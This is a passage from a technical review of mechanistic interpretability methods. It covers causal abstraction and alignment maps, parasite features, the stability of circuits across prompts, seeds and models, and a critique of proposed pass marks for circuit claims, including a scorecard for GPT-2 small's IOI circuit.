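Experiments on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation allow a direct comparison of levels of description. The network should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that earlier experiments could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of individual neurons,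 but that the algorithm did fit after a rotation of the hidden layer. For this network, directions in activation space are a better level of description than neurons.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restricted map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. At each layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activation. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

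Roughly, the proof works because an activation that only one input produces identifies that input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's output after a given swap and select an activation that makes the network produce the same output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On IOI, their algorithm used one intermediate variable, which encoded whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models. The map also fitted trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. With a linear map on the 410-million-parameter model, IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. This makes the linear result more believable, but they say they cannot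 formally justify this intuition.

Flexible maps can also make it harder to tell where a computation happens. In the network that compares pairs, the two separate comparisons showed up clearly in the early layers with linear maps, but much less clearly in the third. With nonlinear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. IIA stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, so even the nonlinear maps did not fit every algorithm in practice. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

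Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and its consequence, that a network can implement many algorithms in a minimal sense. They argue that, on an interventionist view, the maps are legitimate because they give the researcher real control over the network. But they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. For example, if a child solves the comparison task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also solve it with arrows.

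This requirement does count against the nonlinear maps for IOI, which passed on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from training. An ordinary random split of the data would not have revealed the problem. Researchers who use a learned map should hold out some values of the variable entirely, such as some of the names, and not just some of the prompts.

### Parasite features

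Requiring the map to be linear does not solve the problem either. Suppose we modify the adding network so that neuron 1 computes the total directly from the three inputs, and the network outputs neuron 1's value. Neuron 2 holds the sum of the first two numbers, but no later part of the network uses it. The activations of neurons 1 and 2 are (9, 4) for [1, 3, 5] and (15, 9) for [4, 5, 6].

A linear, reversible map gives the new coordinates u = neuron 2 and v = neuron 1 − neuron 2. For the first input, u is 4 and v is 5. Replacing u with 9, its value for the second input, and converting back gives 9 + 5 = 14 for neuron 1, so the network outputs 14, as the algorithm predicts. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, with an IIA of 100%. Yet the network never uses the sum in neuron 2, and ablating that neuron has no effect on the output. The test succeeds because converting back adds the swapped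 sum to v to set neuron 1, which controls the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call the result of such a connection a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one if some direction in activation space separates the inputs into two groups that are far enough apart and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

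An experiment to show that this happens in real models used a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. In Pythia 1B, using a slightly extended rotation to swap in the gender of another subject had a strong effect on whether the model preferred "is" or "are".

A more realistic case is carrying in two-digit addition. The algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry, and adjusts the tens digit. In 27 + 64 = 91 there is a carry, so replacing the carry value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Researchers had considered this algorithm a plausible account of Llama 3.1 8B, but the carry variable could not be found with rotations. Sutter and colleagues got the swap to work by adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates.

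They then removed the whole two-dimensional subspace from the model, and its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The model apparently doesn't need the carry variable that they seemed to have found with the swap. The paper acknowledges that compensation could hide some of the damage, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. In another experiment, they could make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible algorithm for addition would do.

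A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that some subspace can control the output as the algorithm predicts. To show that the network normally uses this subspace, the researcher also needs to ablate it and compare the damage with that from ablating random subspaces. As a further control, the researcher can fit the same kind of map to a deliberately false algorithm, such as one that adds 7 for a carry. If the false algorithm scores about as well as the real hypothesis, the map is too flexible for a high score to be strong evidence.

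### Small circuits of neurons

Other researchers have looked for finer levels that make circuits small without a learned map. Researchers have often assumed that neurons are a poor choice because each may respond to several unrelated things. Arora and colleagues found that the size of a neuron circuit depends on where one measures the neurons. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a matrix then mixes the neurons to produce the block's output. Circuits made from the activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the entries of the output.

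In a subject-verb agreement task, Llama 3.1 8B must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". A circuit of about 200 neurons selected with RelP is almost perfectly faithful and complete on this task, and a circuit of learned features needs about the same number of units. In another task, which requires finding the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons encode intermediate steps such as the state, and changing these neurons changes the answer.

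These results can be consistent with the low reuse that Li and Subramani found, because the two studies measure different things. Arora and colleagues average the scores over many similar sentences and test the resulting set of neurons as a whole, whereas Li and Subramani compare the circuits of individual prompts. Agreement also depends on a variable with only two values, singular and plural, so the same neurons can plausibly serve every sentence. IOI involves many names, and each may require different neurons.

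Gao and colleagues instead changed the model, using transformers in which as few as about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At any given loss on their simple Python tasks, the smallest circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense model. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One part detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

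Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and one of their own circuits is small but easy to misdescribe. It has 7 nodes and 4 connections, and it determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages the signal from open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the result depends on the length of the text as well as on how deeply the brackets are nested. The obvious description, that the model counts nesting depth, leaves out the effect of length.

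Suppose each open bracket contributes 1 to the total. In a list of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, which is less than one gives in the shorter list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. "Counts nesting depth" is therefore too coarse. A proportional description has to include the length of the list as well as the number of open brackets, because both affect the answer.

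The sparse models also show that small circuits are possible, but not that ordinary models contain them. Sparse models are very inefficient to train, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model to help explain the dense one.

### Whether any level is proportional

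In ordinary language models, none of these levels clearly meets the criterion across tasks. Heads and MLP blocks are usually too coarse, because ablating them removes information that many tasks use. Single neurons and learned features often include details that change from prompt to prompt even when the task stays the same. The neuron circuit for agreement comes closer, but its high faithfulness and low completeness don't show that the neurons carry only grammatical number.

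Steps in an algorithm are the most promising level, since a single variable can cover all the names or sums that count as its values. Interchange interventions also come closest to testing proportionality directly, because they can change these details while keeping the variable fixed. But a positive result is convincing only if the alignment map is simple, works for new values, and finds a subspace that the network needs. The carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B does not meet the last condition.

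The best case is the circuit for closing strings in the weight-sparse model. A single channel carries the type of quotation mark, which has two values that correspond to the two possible answers. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the description covers this task but not everything the nodes do.

Minimality is a poor substitute for proportionality. A minimality test can show that a circuit contains an unnecessary head, but it doesn't compare the head with a direction inside it or with a variable spread over several heads. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit could pass the test even if only a small part of each head's output affected the answer.

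Comparing circuit sizes across levels does not help much either. In Gemma 2 2B, the average feature circuit had 226 units and the average neuron circuit had 2,242, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally necessary and specific. The feature count also leaves out the part of the activation that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, which Li and Subramani held fixed. That part accounted for 6% to 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

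A proportionality test on name mover 9.9 would have to vary the information in the head's output. To test the claim that the head contributes only the name, the researcher can replace its output with one from a sentence that has the same indirect object but a different subject, place and gift. If the logits for the two original names change, the head contributes something besides the name. The researcher should also replace the output with one from a sentence that has a different indirect object, which should raise the logit of the new name. The other name movers still carry the original name, so the researcher may have to swap the outputs of all three name movers together to change the answer.

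## Checking whether the result holds across prompts, training runs and models

Suppose a researcher swaps the outputs of GPT-2 small's name movers on 200 IOI prompts, and the model changes its answer every time. The result still may not hold for sentences with different wording, and another network with the same architecture may not have name movers. The researcher can test for invariance across contexts by keeping the component and the replacement value the same and repeating the experiment with something else changed, such as the prompts or the network.

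### Contexts that can change

| Context | What changes | What stays fixed | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Which prompts the researcher draws | Model, task, source of prompts | The sample was too small, or many components lie near the cut-off |
| Paraphrase | Wording | Model, question, answer | The component responds to the template |
| Input format | Symbols, prose or code | Model, required calculation | Formats use different mechanisms, or one mechanism gets worse inputs from some formats |
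| Related inputs | For example, rarer words or longer numbers | Model, rule that gives the answer | The claim covers only part of the task |
| Training seed | Random starting weights, sometimes also the order of the data | Architecture, training data | The result describes one trained network |
| Checkpoint | Amount of training | Training run | The mechanism was still changing |
| Model size | Number and width of layers | Model family, usually the training data | The mechanism depends on capacity |
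| Model family | Architecture, tokenizer, training data | Task | Any of these differences matters |

A failure is easier to explain when less has changed. If a result fails on a paraphrase, the cause is either the new wording or chance. If it fails in another model family, the researcher can't tell whether the architecture, the tokenizer or the training data made the difference.

### What should stay the same

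The researcher also has to decide whether the claim is about a list of components, their causal effect or an algorithm. For IOI, the list is the 26 heads. One causal effect is the fall in the logit difference when a researcher ablates the S-inhibition heads. The algorithm is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

The list of connections can change while the algorithm stays the same. If a task needs ten connections, each with an identical backup, and a search keeps one of each pair at random, two runs will agree on five pairs on average. The two circuits then share 5 of 15 distinct connections, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, although both work perfectly and compute the same thing.

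A component can also keep its role while its signal changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name mover carried entirely different internal signals on different sentence templates.

Overlap only compares lists of components. To compare effects, the researcher can ablate the same components in both contexts, or take a circuit found in one context and measure its faithfulness in the other. To compare algorithms, the researcher can use interchange interventions to test the same hypothesis in each context.

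### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should be reported with a measure of its uncertainty. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of connections in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt.

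They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They also ran it on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts, but they had no paraphrases for agreement. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the overlap divided by its mean.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Coefficient of variation | Mean overlap without agreement | GPT-2 small on IOI |
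|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar, and something else probably differed between the two experiments. In the base Llama model, for example, the IOI circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. When a circuit disagrees with the model that often, its instability is poor evidence about how the model works. The results for GPT-2 small are more informative, since its bootstrap circuits for IOI disagreed with the model on only 11%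 of prompts.

Several of the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama also had only six or seven connections, and replacing one connection out of six reduces the overlap from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their table of bootstrap results, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

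They also measured how much the effect of a single connection varies between prompts, by ablating every connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. If a connection changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average, the standard deviation would be about 0.1, and on many prompts the effect would be below 0.1 or above 0.3. Because the ablations give exact effects, this variation comes from differences between prompts, not measurement error.

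The average can still be precise. With 100 independent prompts, its standard error would be 0.01. Gradient-based estimates are noisier. Their standard deviation often exceeds the mean, so the standard error would be 0.02 or more. Errors this small hardly affect a strong connection, but they can move a borderline one across the cut-off and change the list.

The stability of a circuit's component list also depends on whether the components are attention heads or neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, repeated its circuit search with five random seeds and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. In the model ESM-3, it kept 149 of the 180 attention heads that appeared in any circuit, but only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons. Part of this difference arises because each circuit contained about 158 of the 180 heads, so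 the circuits had to share most of them.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

Instead of only measuring instability, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the components that cause it. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining prompts.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component appears in the circuit.
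4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and reject it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The formula holds because the random deletion removes all r changed prompts from a run with probability pʳ, and the search then receives the same data as it would have without the changes. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. In the image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. One change can lower the share by at most 0.4, to 0.55, so the component still appears in most runs. Two changes could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one change (r = 1). With the same τ, a guarantee for 59 changes would require deleting about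 99% of the prompts in each run.

The argument shows only that the component would still appear in most runs, not that the method would certify it again. Suppose the search includes a component unless one prompt is present. On a dataset without that prompt, the component appears in every run and passes. If someone adds the prompt, the component appears in only 60% of runs, and the method abstains. Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by the edits, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

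The guarantee also does not establish whether the components cause the behaviour, or whether they matter on a different kind of prompt. If every prompt uses the same template, a component that responds to the template will appear in every run. The evidence for other kinds of prompts is experimental. On a harder version of IOI with shifted prompts, the best certified circuit in GPT-2 small was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the best ordinary circuit. On IOI prompts like those used in the search, both were 100% accurate, but the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections.

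The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. Certified circuits for individual classes were 94% accurate, ordinary circuits 60% and the full model 7%. But each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always predicts that class would score 100%. The certified circuits are also not a faithful account of the model, because they are right on most of the photographs that the model gets wrong.

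### Rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a change in the list of connections reflects a change in the computation. Each prompt in their copying task has five random words, followed by a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should then produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture. The rule for the answer is the same in every band.

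They used ACDC with resampling to find three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in total.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

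In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band overlap by only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Word frequency therefore accounts for very little of the difference between circuits, and the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Transfer efficiency measures how much one band's own connections help the other bands, as a share of how much they help that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections that all five conditions share and added the connections that appear only in one band's circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point. In every model except the smallest,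 connections shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for a single mechanism. A control experiment supports this conclusion. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that the rules depended on different components. Their method detected this difference, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

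However, the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Transfer efficiency in this model also fell to 66% with mean ablation instead of resampling. The evidence for a single copying mechanism is still good, but a circuit found on common words may leave out connections that the model needs for rare ones.

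The conclusion about any one circuit depends on how finely the researcher evaluates it. The core in Pythia-1.4B was about 12% accurate when all other connections were ablated. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. The same core was about 97% accurate by that method, so it would seem to account for the task almost completely. The coarser test also hides differences between circuits, because it restores many of the connections on which they differ.

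### Circuit stability and generalization

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing the effects of all connections. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and gives each connection e a score in each subtask s:

c_s(e) = average change in the performance measure when e is ablated

Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between these scores for two randomly chosen subtasks. If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, circuit stability is the lowest of the averages.

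Sun split addition in Gemma 2 2B into 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths from one to eight digits. When a correlation of at least 0.6 counted as a match, the subtasks formed roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. The order also affected the model's accuracy, which was 70% when a six-digit number came before a two-digit number and 47% when it came after.

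Sun takes this as evidence that the model doesn't apply one general method of addition. But with a criterion of 0.4, all 64 subtasks form a single group, so the number of circuits counted as different depends on the criterion. The scores may also differ because longer numbers take up more token positions, even if the steps are the same. Sun acknowledges that the measure doesn't account for whether two different circuits carry out the same algorithm.

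The measure can show when a model treats irrelevant changes as relevant. In expressions that contain only True, False and "not", adding brackets never changes the answer. But Phi-1.5, a language model from Microsoft, had significantly different scores with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should respond to them. The scores differed again, but accuracy was stable. Low circuit stability is therefore a problem only if the change in context should not affect the computation.

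The link with generalization is a correlation observed in a few tasks and models. In a final case study, prompting two larger models to reason step by step made them more accurate and more stable on questions about sport. But Sun divided the questions into subtasks at random, so the increase in stability shows less variation between samples, not better generalization to a new kind of question.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

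Changing the input format tests whether a mechanism depends on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same sums written as equations, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later MLP layers by their effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the three lists overlapped most for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less for longer lists, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons.

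They kept only the neurons common to all three lists active in the later MLP layers and mean-ablated the others there. About 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all the performance on addition and subtraction. They also ablated the shared neurons, which did far more damage than ablating the same number of random ones. Both tests left the attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the last part of the calculation.

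In one test, Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures occur when this circuit is in the wrong state.

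However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. The copied neurons were in layers 16 and later, and a linear classifier could read the answer from the activations from layer 19 onwards. The transfer shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in any format, but not that the calculation before that point is the same across formats. The wrong state could come from an earlier step that is specific to the format.

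They also classified the neurons by the pattern each one responds to, such as results within a certain range or with a certain last digit. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats, ranging from 20.1% for multiplication to 53.9% for addition. Partial agreement was much higher, with the classifications in two formats overlapping by 0.75 on average. The list of neurons and its effect on the answer therefore vary less across formats than the roles of the individual neurons. In the copying task, by contrast, the list varied while the computation apparently stayed the same.

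### Retrained, younger and larger models

After retraining, the list of components can't stay the same in any literal sense. As Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason for head 9 to do the same job in two training runs. Trott proposes five ways in which components in different models could correspond:

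- They have the same function.
- They occupy a similar position, such as the middle layers.
- They develop at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They have a similar location in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, though earlier in larger models. Their positions in the network varied considerably more than this timing, so claims about when the heads develop generalize better than claims about their location. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, which does not establish what they cause.

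In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) also compared attention patterns, using up to 50 retrained versions of each small model. They matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another version. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Training with a form of weight decay, which keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more consistent. Two teams using the same architecture and data could therefore find different degrees of invariance if they chose different training settings.

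The clearest evidence on causal effects comes from He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. They studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in random seed, and looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to an IOI prompt. To test a set, they replaced its outputs at the last token with those from a prompt with a different answer. The set passed if the model then ranked the other answer above the original more than 90% of the time.

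All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate on IOI. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three heads. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head passed the swap test on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another. A researcher who studied just one of these networks could have concluded either that a single head carries the answer or that no single head does, depending on the network.

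The number of heads also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, but the best single head's success rate fell from 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads changed size 12 times between successive checkpoints. Some of these changes may be trivial, because a fall from 91% to 89% is enough to raise the count from one head to two, but the fall to 29% is not. A circuit found at one checkpoint may no longer be accurate at the next, even if the model performs just as well.

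The number of heads needed also varies with model size, but not in a consistent direction. He and colleagues tested three models from one family, all of which named the capital of a given country with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three.

These counts don't show that the algorithm changed, since several heads in one model may share the work that a single head does in another. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the IOI algorithm stayed stable during Pythia's training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual components changed. The claim that Pythia models find the names and discard the repeated one may therefore be invariant across seeds and sizes, even though the claim that three heads copy the answer is not.

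### How wide a range a claim must survive

For Woodward, invariance is a matter of degree, and some changes in background conditions matter more than others because they are common or important for the purpose at hand. For example, a shot through the heart would not kill in some imaginable circumstances, but these are so far-fetched that they count for little.

On this view, the claim determines the range of conditions under which the result must hold. The claim "Head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small" should hold for new names and new sentence templates. It does not have to hold after retraining, because it is about one network. "Small language models use name-copying heads" is about a population of networks, so testing one network on a million prompts still gives a sample of one. A company that monitors a deployed model by watching one component needs the result to hold on the inputs that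 users send, and has to repeat the test after every update.

Checklists tend to replace this judgement with a count by requiring a result to hold across a fixed number of kinds of context. Fixing the number in advance makes studies easier to compare and makes it harder for researchers to leave out contexts in which their result failed. But a count gives every context the same weight. A circuit could survive resampling, paraphrase and a change to a neighbouring checkpoint, then fail in every retrained model. That would support a claim about one network but count against a claim about the architecture. A researcher could also pass by making only very mild changes, such as replacing one word in each prompt.

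It is better to name the relevant contexts before testing and then sample from them. If a mechanism appears in all n of n independently retrained models, the researcher can be 95% confident that it appears in at least a share 0.05^(1/n) of such models. That minimum share is 74% for ten models, 55% for five and only 5% for one, so finding a circuit in one network is almost no evidence of how common it is, unless there is some other reason to expect it in others.

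A result that holds on average in one context can also fail on some inputs within it, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found for the IOI and docstring circuits. A few such failures may be acceptable if the claim describes typical behaviour, but a single failure may refute a safety claim that a component always controls some behaviour.

After a failure, the researcher can narrow the claim. If the IOI circuit fails when the gift is a kiss or a necklace, it may still describe how GPT-2 small handles sentences about drinks and books. But the researcher should test the narrower claim on new prompts, because almost any circuit will look invariant on the old prompts once the known failures are excluded.

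## Setting pass marks and reaching a verdict

Besides choosing the contexts, a researcher has to decide how large an effect, or how close a match, is good enough. Interpretability researchers have not agreed on pass marks. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs standardised evaluation and propose their own framework.

The most explicit pass marks come from Mechanistic Validity, the online guide to testing claims about circuits. Its front page lists no author and describes the project as a way of organising existing methods, not a source of new measurements, so the marks are proposals.

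### The proposed marks

Most of the marks appear in Mechanistic Validity's *Internal Validity* and Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, both dated May 2026.

| Criterion | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Share of performance lost when the circuit is ablated | Above 0.10, with random sets of equal size below 0.05 |
| Sufficiency | Performance of the circuit alone, divided by the full model's | At least 0.70 on held-out prompts |
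| Specificity | Necessity for the target task, divided by necessity for a related task | Above 1.0 |
| Minimality | Faithfulness lost when one member is ablated and the rest are intact | Above 0.02 for every member |
| Convergence | Jaccard overlap between components found by independent methods | At least 0.5 |
| Consistency | Replication across prompts, training seeds and checkpoints | Two of the three |
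| Confound control | Results under different ablation methods | Two methods agree |

Some of these marks are easy to meet. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4. Ablating the circuit lowers it to 3.5, a necessity of 0.125, while ablating random sets lowers it to 3.85, a necessity of about 0.04. The circuit alone reaches 2.9, a recovery of 0.725, so the circuit passes on necessity and sufficiency. If its necessity for a related task is 0.12, the specificity ratio is 1.04 and it also passes on specificity. Yet the model keeps seven eighths of its logit difference without the circuit, and the ablation harms the related task almost as much as the target task.

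### Where the numbers come from

Mechanistic Validity does not derive its pass marks from data or from the consequences of a wrong decision. In *Criterion I2*, it describes 70% recovery as "a standard threshold" without giving a source. The three published circuits listed there for comparison score 87%, 89.5% and 93%. Because all three pass, they don't show that 70% separates good circuits from bad ones. The mark of 0.02 for minimality is only a suggested default. *Criterion C5* gives 0.5 as a reasonable overlap for circuits of up to 20 components, but the IOI circuit has 26.

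The limit for random sets is also the same whatever the size of the circuit. A random set of 26 heads from GPT-2 small contains 4.7 members of the IOI circuit on average, so ablating it could easily reduce the logit difference by more than 5%. The real circuit would then fail the test because of its control. Ablating a single random head is much less likely to exceed the limit.

A ratio is a poor measure of specificity when the effects are small. A circuit with a necessity of 0.12 for its own task and 0.01 for another has a ratio of 12. If the figures are 0.90 and 0.30, the ratio is only 3, although the difference between them is more than five times as large.

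### Marks that conflict

*Construct Validity* classes an overlap between 0.3 and 0.6 as moderate and recommends investigating the discrepancies. With a pass mark of 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 fails and one of 0.55 passes, although both are moderate. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check* uses different bands, which make an overlap of 0.65 moderate rather than strong and 0.35 weak rather than moderate. It also treats an overlap below 0.1 as a failure, which leaves results between 0.1 and 0.5 without a clear verdict.

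Two lists of 20 heads reach 0.5 only if they share at least 14. How demanding this is depends on how reliably each method reproduces its own list.

The rules on ablation methods conflict more seriously. Zero and mean ablation do not count as independent under the convergence criterion, because both are interventions and have similar confounds. But the criterion for confound control can be met with any two ablation methods, so a researcher could pass by comparing only zero and mean ablation, even though *Internal Validity* warns that both can produce off-distribution activations. Mechanistic Validity partly addresses this in *Criterion I5*, which calls for resampling as well.

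The two methods can reasonably be less independent when checking for an artefact than when confirming a circuit by separate evidence, but they should at least not share the suspected fault. For example, if the concern is unnatural activations, one method should be resampling.

The marks for specificity and consistency also vary. For specificity, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* requires a selectivity index above 10 or "meaningful task separation", while *Internal Validity* requires a ratio above 1.0. For consistency, *Verdict Tier 3* replaces checkpoints with ablation methods as the third kind of replication. A result that holds for several templates and under two ablation methods would therefore pass the Tier 3 rule but not the original one.

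### The misread 87%

*Internal Validity* reports that mean-ablating the IOI name movers lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.46, and so gives them a necessity of 0.87. This misreads Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.46, which is the gap between the full model and the circuit alone.

The mistake is hard to spot because both readings produce the same number. If 0.46 were what remained after an ablation, the share lost would be (3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 0.87, which is also the share that the circuit keeps. The 0.87 measures the sufficiency of all 26 heads together.

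Ablating the three name movers reduces the logit difference by only 5%, so their necessity by Mechanistic Validity's formula is 0.05. This is below the pass mark, in a range that the guide describes as indistinguishable from random components. That description is wrong here, because backup heads compensate for the ablated name movers.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit correctly reports 87% as recovery, but elsewhere gives it as the damage from ablating the circuit. The main text of the original IOI paper does not report the effect of ablating all 26 heads from the full model.

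### A scorecard for the IOI circuit

| Criterion | Result | At the proposed mark | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of the name movers | 0.05 | Fail | Freezing the backup heads |
| Necessity of all 26 heads | No figure in the paper's main text | Open | – |
| Sufficiency | 0.87 with mean ablation | Pass | A mark of 0.90, or a different ablation method |
| Specificity | Not measured in the original paper | Open | – |
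| Minimality | About 0.01 for the weakest head | Fail | A mark of 0.01 |
| Convergence | About 0, 0.61 or 0.67 | Fail or pass | Which of Mechanistic Validity's estimates is right |
| Consistency | New names and two name orders | Fail | Making the claim about the algorithm, not the heads |
| Confound control | From above 100% to below 50% | Fail | Comparing only methods that happen to agree |
| Role of the S-inhibition heads | 0.51 of attention on the second "John" | Pass | A mark above 0.51 |

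The result for the name movers would probably change if the researcher prevented compensation. In the co-ablation experiments, freezing the eight known backups after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. That is 16% of 3.56, enough to bring the total to roughly 0.21, although the two experiments used different prompts.

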